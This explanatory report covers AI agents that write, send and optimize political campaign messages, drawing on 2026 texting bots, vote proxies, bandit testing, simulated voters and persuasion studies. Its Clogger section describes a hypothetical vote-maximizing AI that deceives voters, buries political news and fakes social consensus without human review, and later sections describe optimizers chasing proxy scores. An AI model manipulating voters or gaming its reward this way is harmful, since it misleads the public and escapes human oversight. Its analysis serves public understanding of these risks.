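# AI agents that optimize campaign messages for votes: how they work, what they can do, and the risks

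## What it means to hand campaign messaging to an AI system

An AI agent that optimizes campaign messages for votes is software that writes political messages, sends them to voters, measures the response and uses the result to write the next ones. It might optimize for a candidate's support in a poll or the number of likely supporters who vote. Campaigns have long done this by hand. Consultants draft several versions of a letter, test them on a sample of voters and mail the one that did best. Campaigns can now give most of that work to one system, which can also hold a conversation with any voter who writes back.

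These agents are built on language models, which are programs trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. This training enables them to write an email or argue a case on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a texting service or a voter database, and lets it take a series of actions toward a goal. The system is a closed loop if it generates messages, sends them, measures the response and changes its next messages without a person deciding each step.

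### The Clogger thought experiment

In *Here's what it might look like if A.I. is deployed to sway elections* (2023), the Harvard political scientist Archon Fung and legal scholar Lawrence Lessig named the closed loop Clogger. They were writing two weeks after a Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, voiced concern that people might use language models to manipulate voters one on one. They asked readers to imagine Clogger as a machine that a campaign buys and whose only objective is to maximize the chance that its candidate wins.

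Clogger would improve in three ways on the targeting that campaigns have used since the early 2000s. First, its language model would write separate messages for each voter, whereas advertisers place a fairly small number of ads. Second, it would make those messages steadily more effective through reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a score and shifts toward whatever scored well. Third, it would take into account each voter's earlier replies and what had worked on other people, allowing it to hold ongoing conversations with millions of voters at once.

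Because the system's only objective is votes, its messages need not be political. Fung and Lessig suggest that Clogger might send an opponent's likely voters material about sports or entertainment to bury the political messages they would otherwise read. It might time off-putting ads, such as ads for incontinence products, to appear alongside the opponent's. It might also manipulate a voter's social media groups to give the impression that the voter's friends all back its candidate. Nobody would know which of these tactics it was using, because the system is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow how it gets from one to the other.

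Clogger also isn't optimized for truth. Its score is based only on votes, so a false message that wins a vote counts as much as an accurate one. Fung and Lessig go further and write that Clogger has no way of knowing what is true or false. Their argument doesn't need that claim, and language models can answer many factual questions correctly.

The last part of Fung and Lessig's argument concerns legitimacy. If one party's presidential campaign used Clogger, the other would feel compelled to respond with a rival machine, which they call Dogger, and the client of the better machine would win. People might have voted for the winner for reasons that had little to do with the winner's policies. The new president could carry out the party's program without a real mandate for it, or do whatever the machine predicted would secure re-election. Fung and Lessig conclude that either way, a machine would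 have won the election, even though the speeches and vote counting went ahead as usual.

Single-mindedness alone doesn't set Clogger apart, since a human consultant is also paid to win. Fung and Lessig's conclusion rests on two further assumptions. First, they assume, without trying to show it, that the machines are powerful enough to decide elections. Experiments have found real but modest effects. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a study in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved opposing voters roughly two to four points on a 100-point scale. Second, they assume that whatever wins votes has little to do with policy. If voters turn out to move most when given relevant facts about the candidates, a vote-maximizing machine would supply many such facts, and the outcome would look less like a hijacked election.

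One difference from the human consultant remains despite both doubts. Many people see a television ad before it airs, and opponents and reporters can watch it afterward. Clogger would send millions of private messages that no one on the campaign had read. So it matters a lot how much of the work a campaign hands over, and examining each part of the system helps to answer that.

### The loop in five steps

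The first step is to choose the reward, the number the system should increase. Clogger's reward is victory, which nobody can observe until the election is over. Ballots are also secret, so nobody can check how a given person voted. Any working system therefore needs a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as survey answers, replies to a text, or the official record of who voted.

In the next step, generation, a language model writes the messages, usually from material the campaign supplies: the candidate's positions, voting record and approved phrases. The messages may be static, such as a letter or an ad, or one side of a conversation.

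The third step, targeting and delivery, determines who receives which message, when, and through what channel. Microtargeting means using data about individuals or small groups to make those choices. It differs from tailoring, which means rewriting the message to suit the recipient, and a campaign can do either without the other.

Measurement, the fourth step, is harder than it looks. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people and 60 percent of them later vote. The campaign can't tell from that figure alone whether the texts had any effect, because most of those people might have voted anyway. The standard solution is a randomized experiment. The campaign picks at random who gets the message, and the people left out form the control group. Since only chance determined who was in each group, a difference in turnout too large to be luck must come from the message.

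A letter-writing program in Wisconsin provides an example of such a result. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* reports that one kind of letter, which the group calls "Social", raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points among people whose baseline turnout was 33 percent. This means about 336 of every 1,000 people voted instead of 330. A percentage-point effect is the difference between two percentages. Expressed as a *percent* increase over the baseline, the same effect is nearly 2 percent, and advertising for persuasion tools sometimes relies on readers confusing the two. A second kind of letter had a measured effect of 0.1 points, which Vote Forward considers too small to interpret.

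Detecting small effects takes very large experiments. To detect a 0.6-point change in turnout at that baseline, a campaign needs about 50,000 people in each group for the difference to be at least twice its standard error, the usual rough bar for ruling out luck. Fung and Lessig imagine a disclaimer stating that one message will raise the chance of a voter choosing "Sam Jones" by 0.0002%. They surely picked the number for rhetorical effect, but taken literally, a change that small would require about 500 billion voters per group to confirm in an evenly split electorate, by the same arithmetic. A real Clogger could not use votes to determine which individual messages had worked, so it would have to pool results over many similar messages or use a proxy that is faster and cheaper to measure.

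The fifth step is the update, where the results change what the system does next. The simplest update changes only which messages the software sends. Say a campaign sends two opening texts to 10,000 people each, and the first gets 90 replies and the second gets 130. The software can then send the second text to most of the next batch and the first to a small share, in case the early result was luck. A campaign can also rewrite the instructions it gives the language model, or change the model itself by fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples or rewards. It might train the model on the texts that got replies, so that the model writes more like them. With reinforcement learning, the model would write many texts, receive a score for each, and become more likely to produce the kinds that scored well.

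Fung and Lessig point out that reinforcement learning produced programs that beat every human at chess and Go, but the comparison somewhat overstates how well Clogger could learn. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and learns for certain who won each one, while a campaign has only one election and must rely on proxies for votes until then. In the example of the two texts, the software would have learned which opening gets people to write back, and it would have counted an angry reply as much as a friendly one.

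### Degrees of delegation

A campaign can hand over any of these steps and keep the rest. In the mildest case, a staff member asks a language model for five versions of an email, edits one and decides who gets it. A campaign hands over more when software also tests the drafts, even if people still choose among them. For example, Grow Progress' *From Risk to Winning Strategy* describes how the political fund of A Better Wisconsin Together, a progressive group, used rapid message testing during an earlier Wisconsin Supreme Court race to inform its directors' decisions.

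A campaign delegates more when an AI system converses with voters, because nobody can approve a reply before the voter has asked the question. The campaign can approve the source material and leave the wording to the model, and it can also keep staff on call. *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns* (Mitchell, 2026) describes IONCandidate, a texting product launched in June 2026 that answers incoming texts in the candidate's voice and passes sensitive or complicated exchanges to staff. Without the staff, the model would handle every exchange alone. If software also decides whom to contact and what to send, based on measured results, the loop is closed and people choose only the reward and some outer limits.

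A campaign can give up two kinds of control over its messages, and it can give up one without the other. The first is having staff read every message before voters receive it. The second is having people decide whether results should change the messages. Online ad platforms have long taken over the second in a narrow form, by automatically moving an advertiser's money toward whichever human-made ad gets more clicks. Campaign chatbots mostly involve giving up only the first, since they improvise every sentence within a strategy that people set.

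### Wisconsin, April 2026

The best-documented chatbot campaign took place in Wisconsin, where voters elected Chris Taylor to the state Supreme Court on April 7, 2026 (Wisconsin Court System, 2026). Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned political action committee that supported Taylor, hired a company called Convos. Convos had launched the year before and sells AI text conversations to campaigns.

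According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), Joe Bachman, a cofounder of Defend Our Courts, turned to an AI bot after seeing that most residents were still unsure how they would vote less than two months before the election. The group aimed its texts at "undecided" voters. One text read, "Got any questions about (Chris Taylor's) record and why it matters?" The sender introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions at any time before election day.

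Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, a rate of about 0.9 percent. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports more than a million voters messaged and more than 10,000 *conversations* in under three weeks. The number of people who responded and the number of conversations can differ, because someone who texts back "stop" has responded without having a conversation, and one person can start several conversations on different days. These counts are all rounded minimums from the organizations that ran the program, so they show little beyond its scale.

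Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the assistant differs from ChatGPT and similar chatbots because it relies solely on data from Defend Our Courts. KSL reports that Convos uses models "trained entirely" on a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points. That can hardly be literally true, because no model learns to converse in English from one candidate's website. Convos probably uses the approach that CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes for campaign texting agents in general, in which an ordinary language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, is given campaign-approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. Limiting the source material makes invented claims less likely, but the model still composes each reply, and no one reads it before it is sent.

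Taylor won by 20 points, PBS Wisconsin reported, but the win is not evidence that the texts worked. Neither organization has reported a control group, and a candidate who wins by that much would have won without ten thousand text conversations.

### Texting agents in the midterms

Campaigns used chatbots to speak for candidates before the current language models existed. Mark Kelly's 2020 Senate campaign in Arizona said it engaged more than 180,000 voters through Facebook Messenger in the first month of its program, according to VentureBeat's *How Mark Kelly used conversational AI to help win a Senate seat*. Newer models added the ability to respond to almost any question and stay on message for as long as the voter wants to continue.

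By the summer of 2026, a small industry was selling this. Convos had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and wanted more than 100 in 2026. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reported that it had about 50 by July. Vector Political, a competitor, had by then sent 2.5 million texts that year and counted between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations. Marty Santalucia, a partner there, told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 percent of those continue for ten or more texts. The response rate is hard to reconcile with the totals, which come to about one conversation per hundred texts, much as in Wisconsin. Perhaps each person got several texts, or perhaps many responses were too short for the company to count as conversations.

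One customer was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia against the Republican incumbent, Riley Moore. Parsi told CBS News of being "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centers that lacked local consent. The campaign still used AI chatbots to text voters, reasoning that the tool would help people feel that someone was listening. Parsi called this probably the campaign's most complicated decision. According to CBS News, such agents can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds.

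People usually keep control of the opening message. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns in new technology, told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the recipient answers. But Andrew Missey, the other founder of Convos, says in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that the agent itself sends the "starter texts". The difference is probably small, because a campaign can approve an opening message once and send it to a million people, whether a person or the agent does the sending.

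Some of the strongest objections come from inside the texting business. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told NPR that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, and that a disclaimer helps but defeats the original purpose of such texting. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which serves progressive groups, worries that a chatbot will give out false information, or that someone will coax it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both companies compete with the AI firms, which may influence their views. But Rifkin's worry has a basis in how these systems work, because the campaign learns what the chatbot wrote only after the voter has read it.

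### Phone calls, simulated voters and the two parties

Phone agents have a shorter record. In 2023 the startup Civox supplied an AI caller named Ashley to Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania. iNFOnews reported that Ashley had completed more than 1,000 two-way calls with likely primary voters by the time Daniels announced the partnership. In April 2026 a Republican operative told Axios (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*) that AI agents would soon phone voters to try to persuade them to support the party's candidates. The operative was describing a plan, which is not evidence that any such calls took place.

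The same article describes a use of AI that involves no contact with voters. Republican strategists were using a product called Aaru to build simulated voters, which are language models told to answer as voters in a particular area would. The strategists could poll them on a candidate, an issue, or their reaction to an ad, faster and more cheaply than with a real survey. Another product, MiroFish, let operatives load polling data and news stories and ask how an event such as the end of the Iran war might change voters' behavior. The strategists spoke well of these tools, but that doesn't establish whether simulated answers match real ones.

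Republicans took up AI faster overall. In a March 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, cited by Axios, 64 percent of Republican consultants used AI daily in their work, compared with 49 percent of Democratic consultants. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Gemini for coding, data analysis and some other tasks. In the NPR report, Wilson attributes the gap to the two big political arguments about AI, over its environmental footprint and its effect on labor and unions, which weigh on Democrats but hardly trouble Republicans. Axios also points to Democratic operatives' worries about privacy and their own jobs.

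However, the survey measures daily use for any purpose, including summarizing a memo. The named cases of AI systems talking to voters lean the other way: Defend Our Courts, Parsi, Daniels and Kelly are all Democrats or allied with them. This may reflect who is willing to be named. Vendors told NPR that their clients prefer not to go public, partly to protect a competitive advantage and partly because they can't tell how voters will react.

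### How much of the loop campaigns have automated

Sorted by the five steps, the uses of AI look like this.

| Case | Reward | Generation | Targeting and delivery | Measurement | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clogger (imagined) | Victory, fixed at the start | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Texting agents (Convos, Vector Political) | People | People write the source material, AI writes the replies | People set the audience, software delivers | AI logs questions and concerns | People, using those logs |
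| Simulated voters (Aaru, MiroFish) | People | People, sometimes with AI drafts | People | AI, on simulated voters | People |
| Survey testing (Grow Progress) | People | People | People | Software, on real respondents | People |

The update entry for texting agents is the most open to doubt. NPR writes that the bots learn what each voter wants and that this information shapes future campaign messages, which could describe an automatic process. KSL's fuller description suggests instead that Convos gives the campaign detailed information on the most common questions and frustrations, and the campaign decides what to do about them. Within one conversation, the model adapts to what the voter just wrote, as any chatbot does, without measuring whether earlier messages won anyone over.

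No public account up to December 2026 describes a campaign that had an AI system adjust its messages automatically with votes, or a serious proxy for votes, as the reward. But the vendors' clients disclose so little that such a campaign could have gone unreported. A slower version may be forming, in which data from one election is used to improve messages in the next. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reported after the midterms that the data AI companies had accumulated would help them aim future ads at very specific audiences.

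A campaign could have a language model draft a thousand openings, score them on simulated voters, text the best ones to real people and use the replies in the next round. The separate parts are already sold commercially, and the models available today are capable enough, but the campaign would have to trust the simulated voters' scores when choosing which messages to send.

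## Turning votes into a reward: polls, turnout records and simulated voters

A campaign can't train a system on votes themselves, so it needs simulated voters or some other stand-in. Ballots are secret, but officials publish results by precinct, so a campaign could send one message to a random half of a state's precincts and a different message to the rest, then compare the candidate's share in each half. However, reinforcement learning needs many scores, and each election would provide only one, after the campaign has sent its last message.

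An election result is also weak evidence of any message's effect. A candidate's vote share depends on the economy, the opponent, the news and the district's party loyalties, which all usually matter more than a text message. Even a vendor serving a hundred campaigns could hardly tell from the results whether its messages had helped, because the races would differ in so many other ways.

### Five proxies for a vote

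Campaigns can choose among several proxies. The fastest tend to be the furthest from a vote.

| Proxy | Speed | Cost | Noise | Distance from a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized survey test | Days | A few dollars per person | High | Stated intention, minutes after the message |
| Tracking poll | About a week per round | Tens of thousands of dollars per round | High, with no control group | Stated intention during the real campaign |
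| Replies and clicks | Minutes to hours | Almost nothing beyond sending | Low | Attention, friendly or hostile |
| Turnout in the voter file | Weeks to months after the election | Little beyond sending | High | A real vote, for an unknown candidate |
| Simulated voters | Minutes | Very little | Little random noise, unknown bias | A model's guess at a stated intention |

A randomized survey test recruits people online, shows some of them the message and the rest something unrelated, and asks everyone how they plan to vote. It is the only one of the five that directly measures whether a message changed real people's intentions. The conditions are artificial, though, because participants are paid for their attention and answer right away. Asking people how convincing they find a message is simpler, but *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such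 ratings may overstate real persuasion, partly because people give the answers they think they should.

These tests usually rely on opt-in samples, which anyone can join, and AI has made them easier to cheat. Pew Research Center calculates that someone running five bot accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could collect $30,000 a month. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Atske, 2026) reports that no single method reliably removes bogus respondents. If a fifth of the respondents are bots that ignore the message, the measured effect shrinks by a fifth, and the campaign needs a sample over 50% larger to detect it. If the bots do read the message, some of the responses the campaign pays for come from simulated voters instead of real people.

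Tracking polls put the same questions to a new sample every week or so. They are expensive. QOSHE's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026) cites a provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. They are also imprecise. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes a survey of 5,166 adults over seven days with a margin of error of 1.6 points. Few campaigns can afford polls that large, and the change between two of them would still have a margin of error of about 2.3 points, which is larger than the effect of most messages. Polls of any size also lack a control group, because everyone in them has lived through the same campaign, so they can't show which message caused a change.

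Replies and clicks come quickly and in large numbers, but people also reply to texts that annoy them. The voter file records whether someone voted, but election offices usually take weeks or months to update it. Many states also release daily lists of who has returned an early ballot, which could give software some turnout data before election day, though the lists don't show whom those people voted for.

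### How many people a test needs

Suppose a campaign wants to know which of two messages wins more support. It gives each message to a group of n people and compares the share in each group who say they will vote for the candidate. The usual formula for n is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share who support the candidate and d is the difference the campaign wants to detect, both written as fractions. The 1.96 gives the test a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a difference when the messages are equally good. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a true difference of size d, at 80 percent. The term p(1 − p) measures how much people's answers vary, and they vary most when voters split evenly. Because the formula divides by d squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

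With p at 0.5, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 39,200 people per group. A 0.25-point difference takes about 627,000 per group, or 1.25 million in all, which is more people than Defend Our Courts texted in Wisconsin. At $2.50 per person, a typical price for testing ads, the 1-point test costs $196,000 and the 0.25-point test costs $3.1 million.

By the same formula, detecting the Wisconsin letters' 0.6-point effect on turnout 80 percent of the time takes about 96,000 people per group, rather than the 50,000 estimated earlier. A test with 50,000 per group would miss a true effect that large about half the time.

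Campaigns can reduce the number of people they need by first asking which party each person supports and adjusting for the answer, which removes much of the variation. If such questions predicted three-quarters of the variation in vote choice, the 1-point test would need only about 9,800 people per group. But party predicts the vote less well in primaries and nonpartisan races, where voters may also be easier to persuade.

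Even so, a system that learns from survey answers will learn slowly. A testing budget of $1 million buys 400,000 respondents, enough to measure the differences between about ten messages to within a point if the results aren't adjusted for party. Reinforcement learning on language models usually involves scoring many thousands of outputs.

Replies are far easier to learn from than changes in support. They arrive faster, and because few people reply at all, the reply rate varies much less by chance. Distinguishing a 0.9 percent reply rate from a 1.3 percent one takes about 10,700 people per group, while detecting the same 0.4-point gap in support takes 245,000. A campaign that wants its software to improve every week will therefore be tempted to use replies as the reward, even though its goal is to win votes.

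### Bandit algorithms

An ordinary experiment keeps sending the worse message to half the people until the test ends. A bandit algorithm shifts toward the better message along the way. It takes its name from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits": a gambler with several machines has to work out which pays best while paying to play each one. Thompson sampling, a common version, works like this when the reward is a reply:

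1. For each message, the software keeps a range of plausible reply rates and a probability for each rate. The range is wide at first.
2. Before sending a text, it draws one rate at random from each message's range.
3. It sends the message with the highest draw.
4. It records whether the person replied and updates that message's range, which narrows as results come in.
5. It repeats the process for the next person.

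The random draws keep the software from dropping a message too early. Say two opening texts have each gone to 1,000 people, with 9 replies to one and 13 to the other. The likely ranges for their reply rates still overlap a lot, so about one in five of the next texts will use the one with fewer replies. After 10,000 texts each, with 90 and 130 replies, the share falls to about one in 300.

A bandit needs many answers to detect a small difference between messages. Suppose the reward is stated support, and the true level of support is 50% after one message and 51% after the other. With 1,000 answers per message, the software will pick the weaker message about a third of the time. Cutting that to one in 300 would take roughly 36,000 answers per message.

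Bandits also choose from a fixed set of options, while a language model can write an endless number of messages. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to combine the two in messages encouraging exercise. A bandit chose one of four types of message, such as one that stressed the benefits of exercise or one that compared the person with others, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the text to suit what the person had said about their day. For 28 days, 54 people received messages from one of five systems, chosen at random each day, and the reward was the person's rating of the message from 1 to 5.

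The combined system ran from start to finish, but the bandit added little. The system's messages had an average rating of 3.79, the same as when the language model chose message types on its own. Standard templates averaged 2.76 when the bandit chose them and 2.62 when they were chosen at random. The language model's messages were also longer than the templates, which may explain part of their advantage. The bandit had only 374 ratings to learn from. And in Song and colleagues' formula, a person's circumstances add the same amount to the predicted score of every message type, so the bandit could learn which type worked best overall but not which worked best for a particular person.

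The trial also shows how a reward can differ from the goal. The aim was to get people moving, and high ratings alone don't establish a benefit. Song and colleagues found no clear change in motivation among the 28 participants who completed matching surveys before and after, though that is too few people to rule one out.

### What campaigns' own experiments found

The more a campaign's messages differ in how well they work, the more it can gain from testing them. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) measured these differences using an archive from Swayable, a company that tests ads for campaigns. The archive covers 146 experiments on 617 video ads that 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, with about half a million respondents. It includes every qualifying test, so campaigns couldn't hide unsuccessful ones. Four of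 the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, whose product looks more useful the more ads differ.

Each respondent watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service announcement, such as one about texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Hewitt and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. To estimate how much the ads' effects truly differed, they took the variation in the measured effects and subtracted the part expected by chance.

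| Races | Average effect of an ad | Typical spread between ads (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below president | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below president | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, president | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

These effects come from surveys taken right after viewing, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller ones in the field. The spread between ads is small in absolute terms but about half the average effect, so it's common for one ad to be 50 percent better than average. The 0.5-point estimate is uncertain because the data are also consistent with no spread in those races.

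Hewitt and colleagues then simulated how many votes a Senate campaign would gain by testing its ads. They assumed that untested advertising wins one vote per $200, that an ad costs $15,000 to make and that each test subject costs $2.50. A campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing and about 1,600 more with it. With $5 million, it would win 25,000 votes without testing and about 15,200 more with it. The simulated campaigns did best when they spent 10 to 13 percent of their media budget on tests. Richer campaigns gain more because they can test more ads and then show the best one to more people.

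A campaign can benefit from testing ads even with samples as small as those above. The archive's tests had roughly 350 to 720 people per ad, and by the formula, groups that small can reliably detect only differences of 7 to 11 points. But a campaign has to run something, and the ad that did best in a weak test is still a better bet than one picked at random. The 80 percent standard is for establishing that a difference exists, and choosing an ad requires much less certainty.

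It should expect the winner's score to be too high, however. If 20 equally good ads are each tested with a standard error of 2 points, the top one will on average look 3.7 points better than the typical ad by luck alone. With 1,000 equally good drafts, which a language model can write in an afternoon, the top one will look about 6.5 points better. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The message with the highest score is usually both good and lucky, so it will usually score lower if it is tested again.

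The correction is to shrink each score toward the average. If the true spread is 0.5 points and the standard error is 2, only about 6 percent of an ad's apparent advantage is likely to be real (0.5² / (0.5² + 2²)). An ad that looks 4 points better than average is probably about a quarter of a point better. A bandit partly corrects for this by itself, because it keeps sending the leading message, and the additional results show whether the early ones were luck. But it gives a good message with an unlucky start fewer chances to recover.

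Hewitt and colleagues found little evidence of general rules for making ads persuasive, which would be much cheaper to apply than testing each ad. They had research assistants code the ads for tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and other features that scholars and consultants consider important. Features that predicted success in one set of races mostly failed to in another. Out of 39 chances to find a consistent pattern, they found one. "Pushy" ads did more to improve how people felt about the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but they didn't consistently win more votes, and the coders agreed poorly on how pushy an ad was.

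A language model fine-tuned on one election's winning ads may therefore pick up habits that don't help in the next, though it might also detect patterns that do carry over but are too subtle for a coding sheet. Results seem to last within an election. When Hewitt and colleagues reanalyzed studies that had tested the same policy ads twice, six months apart, the ads that did better the first time also tended to do better the second.

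### How accurate simulated voters are

Simulated voters would remove the cost of all this testing if they reacted as real voters do. Most of the research tests whether they hold the same opinions as real people, which is an easier question.

Simulated voters do reasonably well on questions that pollsters ask constantly. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, their simulations missed by up to 12.8 points. Language models are trained on many articles about Trump's approval rating, so the good results may owe more to published polls than to any simulation of voters. A campaign testing a new attack on a little-known opponent would be asking the kind of question on which the simulations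 did worst.

*Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) found that simulated samples failed to reproduce human response patterns on both political and non-political questions, and that accuracy varied by topic and type of question. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) found simulated surveys especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

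Morris and Leff's reports come from Verasight, which sells surveys, and Smith's from Pew Research Center. Both organizations survey real people, so they have a reason to be critical of simulated respondents. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), by university researchers, found a similar problem. The researchers gave four language models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked the models to predict the respondents' answers. They compared the models with a simple lookup table that gave the most common answer among people with the same details. On questions about American attitudes, no model beat the table, which was right 59 percent of the time. On questions about values across 63 countries, every model did much worse than the table.

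The models also stereotyped people. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67 percent in the models' answers. Chen and colleagues found that the models exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold and would have led someone choosing which group to target to choose the wrong one in half of the American cases. The models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the newest, but larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest, so newer ones won't necessarily fix this. Most of the models reproduced the overall spread of opinion well when asked for the probability of each answer.

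Chen and colleagues tested only demographic descriptions, and richer descriptions might work better. Gallup built simulated respondents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 people and is still checking them against real answers. Researchers at the survey platform Prolific also used interview transcripts and concluded that simulation suits exploration rather than measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

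Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls and averages of real polls with the actual votes in 14 races. The simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while the averages of real polls missed it by 6.4. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.

An optimizing system, however, only needs to predict which message moves people more, not who is ahead, and the evidence for simulation is stronger on that task. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play representative Americans in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones (1 would be a perfect match), equaling or beating human forecasters. The later version, *Large language models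 can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that the correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public when the model's training data ended, so memory can't explain the result. The simulated effects were, however, consistently too large.

A correlation of 0.85 probably overstates how useful this would be to a campaign. The 70 experiments covered different subjects and treatments, and it's easier to tell a strong treatment from a useless one than to rank 20 competent ads for the same candidate. Megastudies are closer to a campaign's problem because they test many treatments against each other. In 15 of them, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of experts. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a correlation of only about 0.5 across 156 experiments in psychology and management. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs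 for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, improved predictions for unseen studies by fine-tuning on 2.9 million real responses, so a campaign with a large archive of past tests might get better results than these.

Even a weak predictor could be useful if it costs almost nothing to run. If simulated scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with the true effects of a campaign's drafts, picking the top scorer out of 1,000 drafts would gain about as much, on average, as knowing for certain which of four drafts was best. The campaign could then test a handful of top scorers on real people before sending anything. The same method would work for deceptive messages, and *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists testing manipulative messages at scale among the risks of simulated publics.

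A campaign that picks a simulator because its answers resemble those of real voters may still get poor predictions of how its messages will affect people. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this approach on an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Realistic answers were only weakly related to accurate predictions of a treatment's effect, and choosing models and prompts for realism sometimes made those predictions worse. A campaign would therefore have to check its simulated voters against real experiments on messages like its own.

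### Goodhart's law

Li's result resembles a wider problem known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. When people optimize a measure, it stops tracking the goal it stood for. The measure and the goal usually rise and fall together because they share some causes. But other things raise the measure without helping the goal, and a system that searches hard enough for high scores will find them.

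Suppose a campaign rewards its system for support measured right after people read a message. One message raises support by 3 points, but almost all of that fades by election day. Another raises it by 2 points, and half of that lasts. The system will choose the first message, even though the second adds more support on election day. Hewitt and colleagues raise this possibility for ordinary ad tests and note that researchers know little about whether some ads' effects last longer than others'.

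Choosing among 20 ads written by people based on their immediate effect may do little harm, since the ads that do best at first may also be among the best on election day. The risk is much greater when a system writes thousands of messages and keeps the ones with the largest immediate effect. It could favor startling claims that voters hear rebutted the next day, so the campaign's test scores would rise while it gained few votes.

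Larger samples fix the winner's curse but not this problem, because they only measure the immediate effect more precisely. The campaign could instead survey the same people again a week later and reward whatever effect remained. Some of them wouldn't answer the second time. Each round of learning would also take at least a week, so a system that started ten weeks before the election would get fewer than ten rounds.

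## How persuasive AI-written messages and conversations are

An optimizing system can only build on the effect that messages already have. Researchers usually measure that effect by paying for people's attention, as in ad tests, so the results describe what happens once someone is reading or talking. The results also depend on which outcome is measured. A policy attitude is a view on an issue such as a carbon tax. Candidate preference is how far a person leans toward one candidate over another, stated vote intention is whom they say they would vote for, and behavior is what they actually do, such as signing a petition. AI has changed all four in experiments, but by very different amounts.

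### Static messages

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Some participants read a short argument by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in favor of a policy, and a control group read something irrelevant. The AI's messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale and support for an assault weapons ban by 1.8. Messages by ordinary members of the public were about as persuasive, raising support by 3.4 and 2.4 points. In the third experiment, on four policies including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, the AI's messages raised support by 3.2 points.

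Those models are now very old, and a campaign needs more than a layperson's skill, since it would otherwise hire a consultant. Bai and colleagues also tried a crude form of message selection by having people pick the best of five AI drafts. The chosen drafts beat the unselected ones by 0.9 points on average, just short of statistical significance.

About 94 percent of the people who read an AI-written message and were asked about its author thought a human had written it. Knowing that an AI wrote it might not have made them less receptive. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes a second Stanford study, in which researchers prepared arguments against participants' own views and told some participants that an AI had written the argument and others that a person had. Those who thought it came from an AI were more open to the argument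 and more willing to share it. Zakary Tormala, one of the researchers, thinks this is partly because people assume an AI is well informed and isn't trying to persuade them. People are unlikely to assume the same of a campaign chatbot that introduces itself as working for a candidate.

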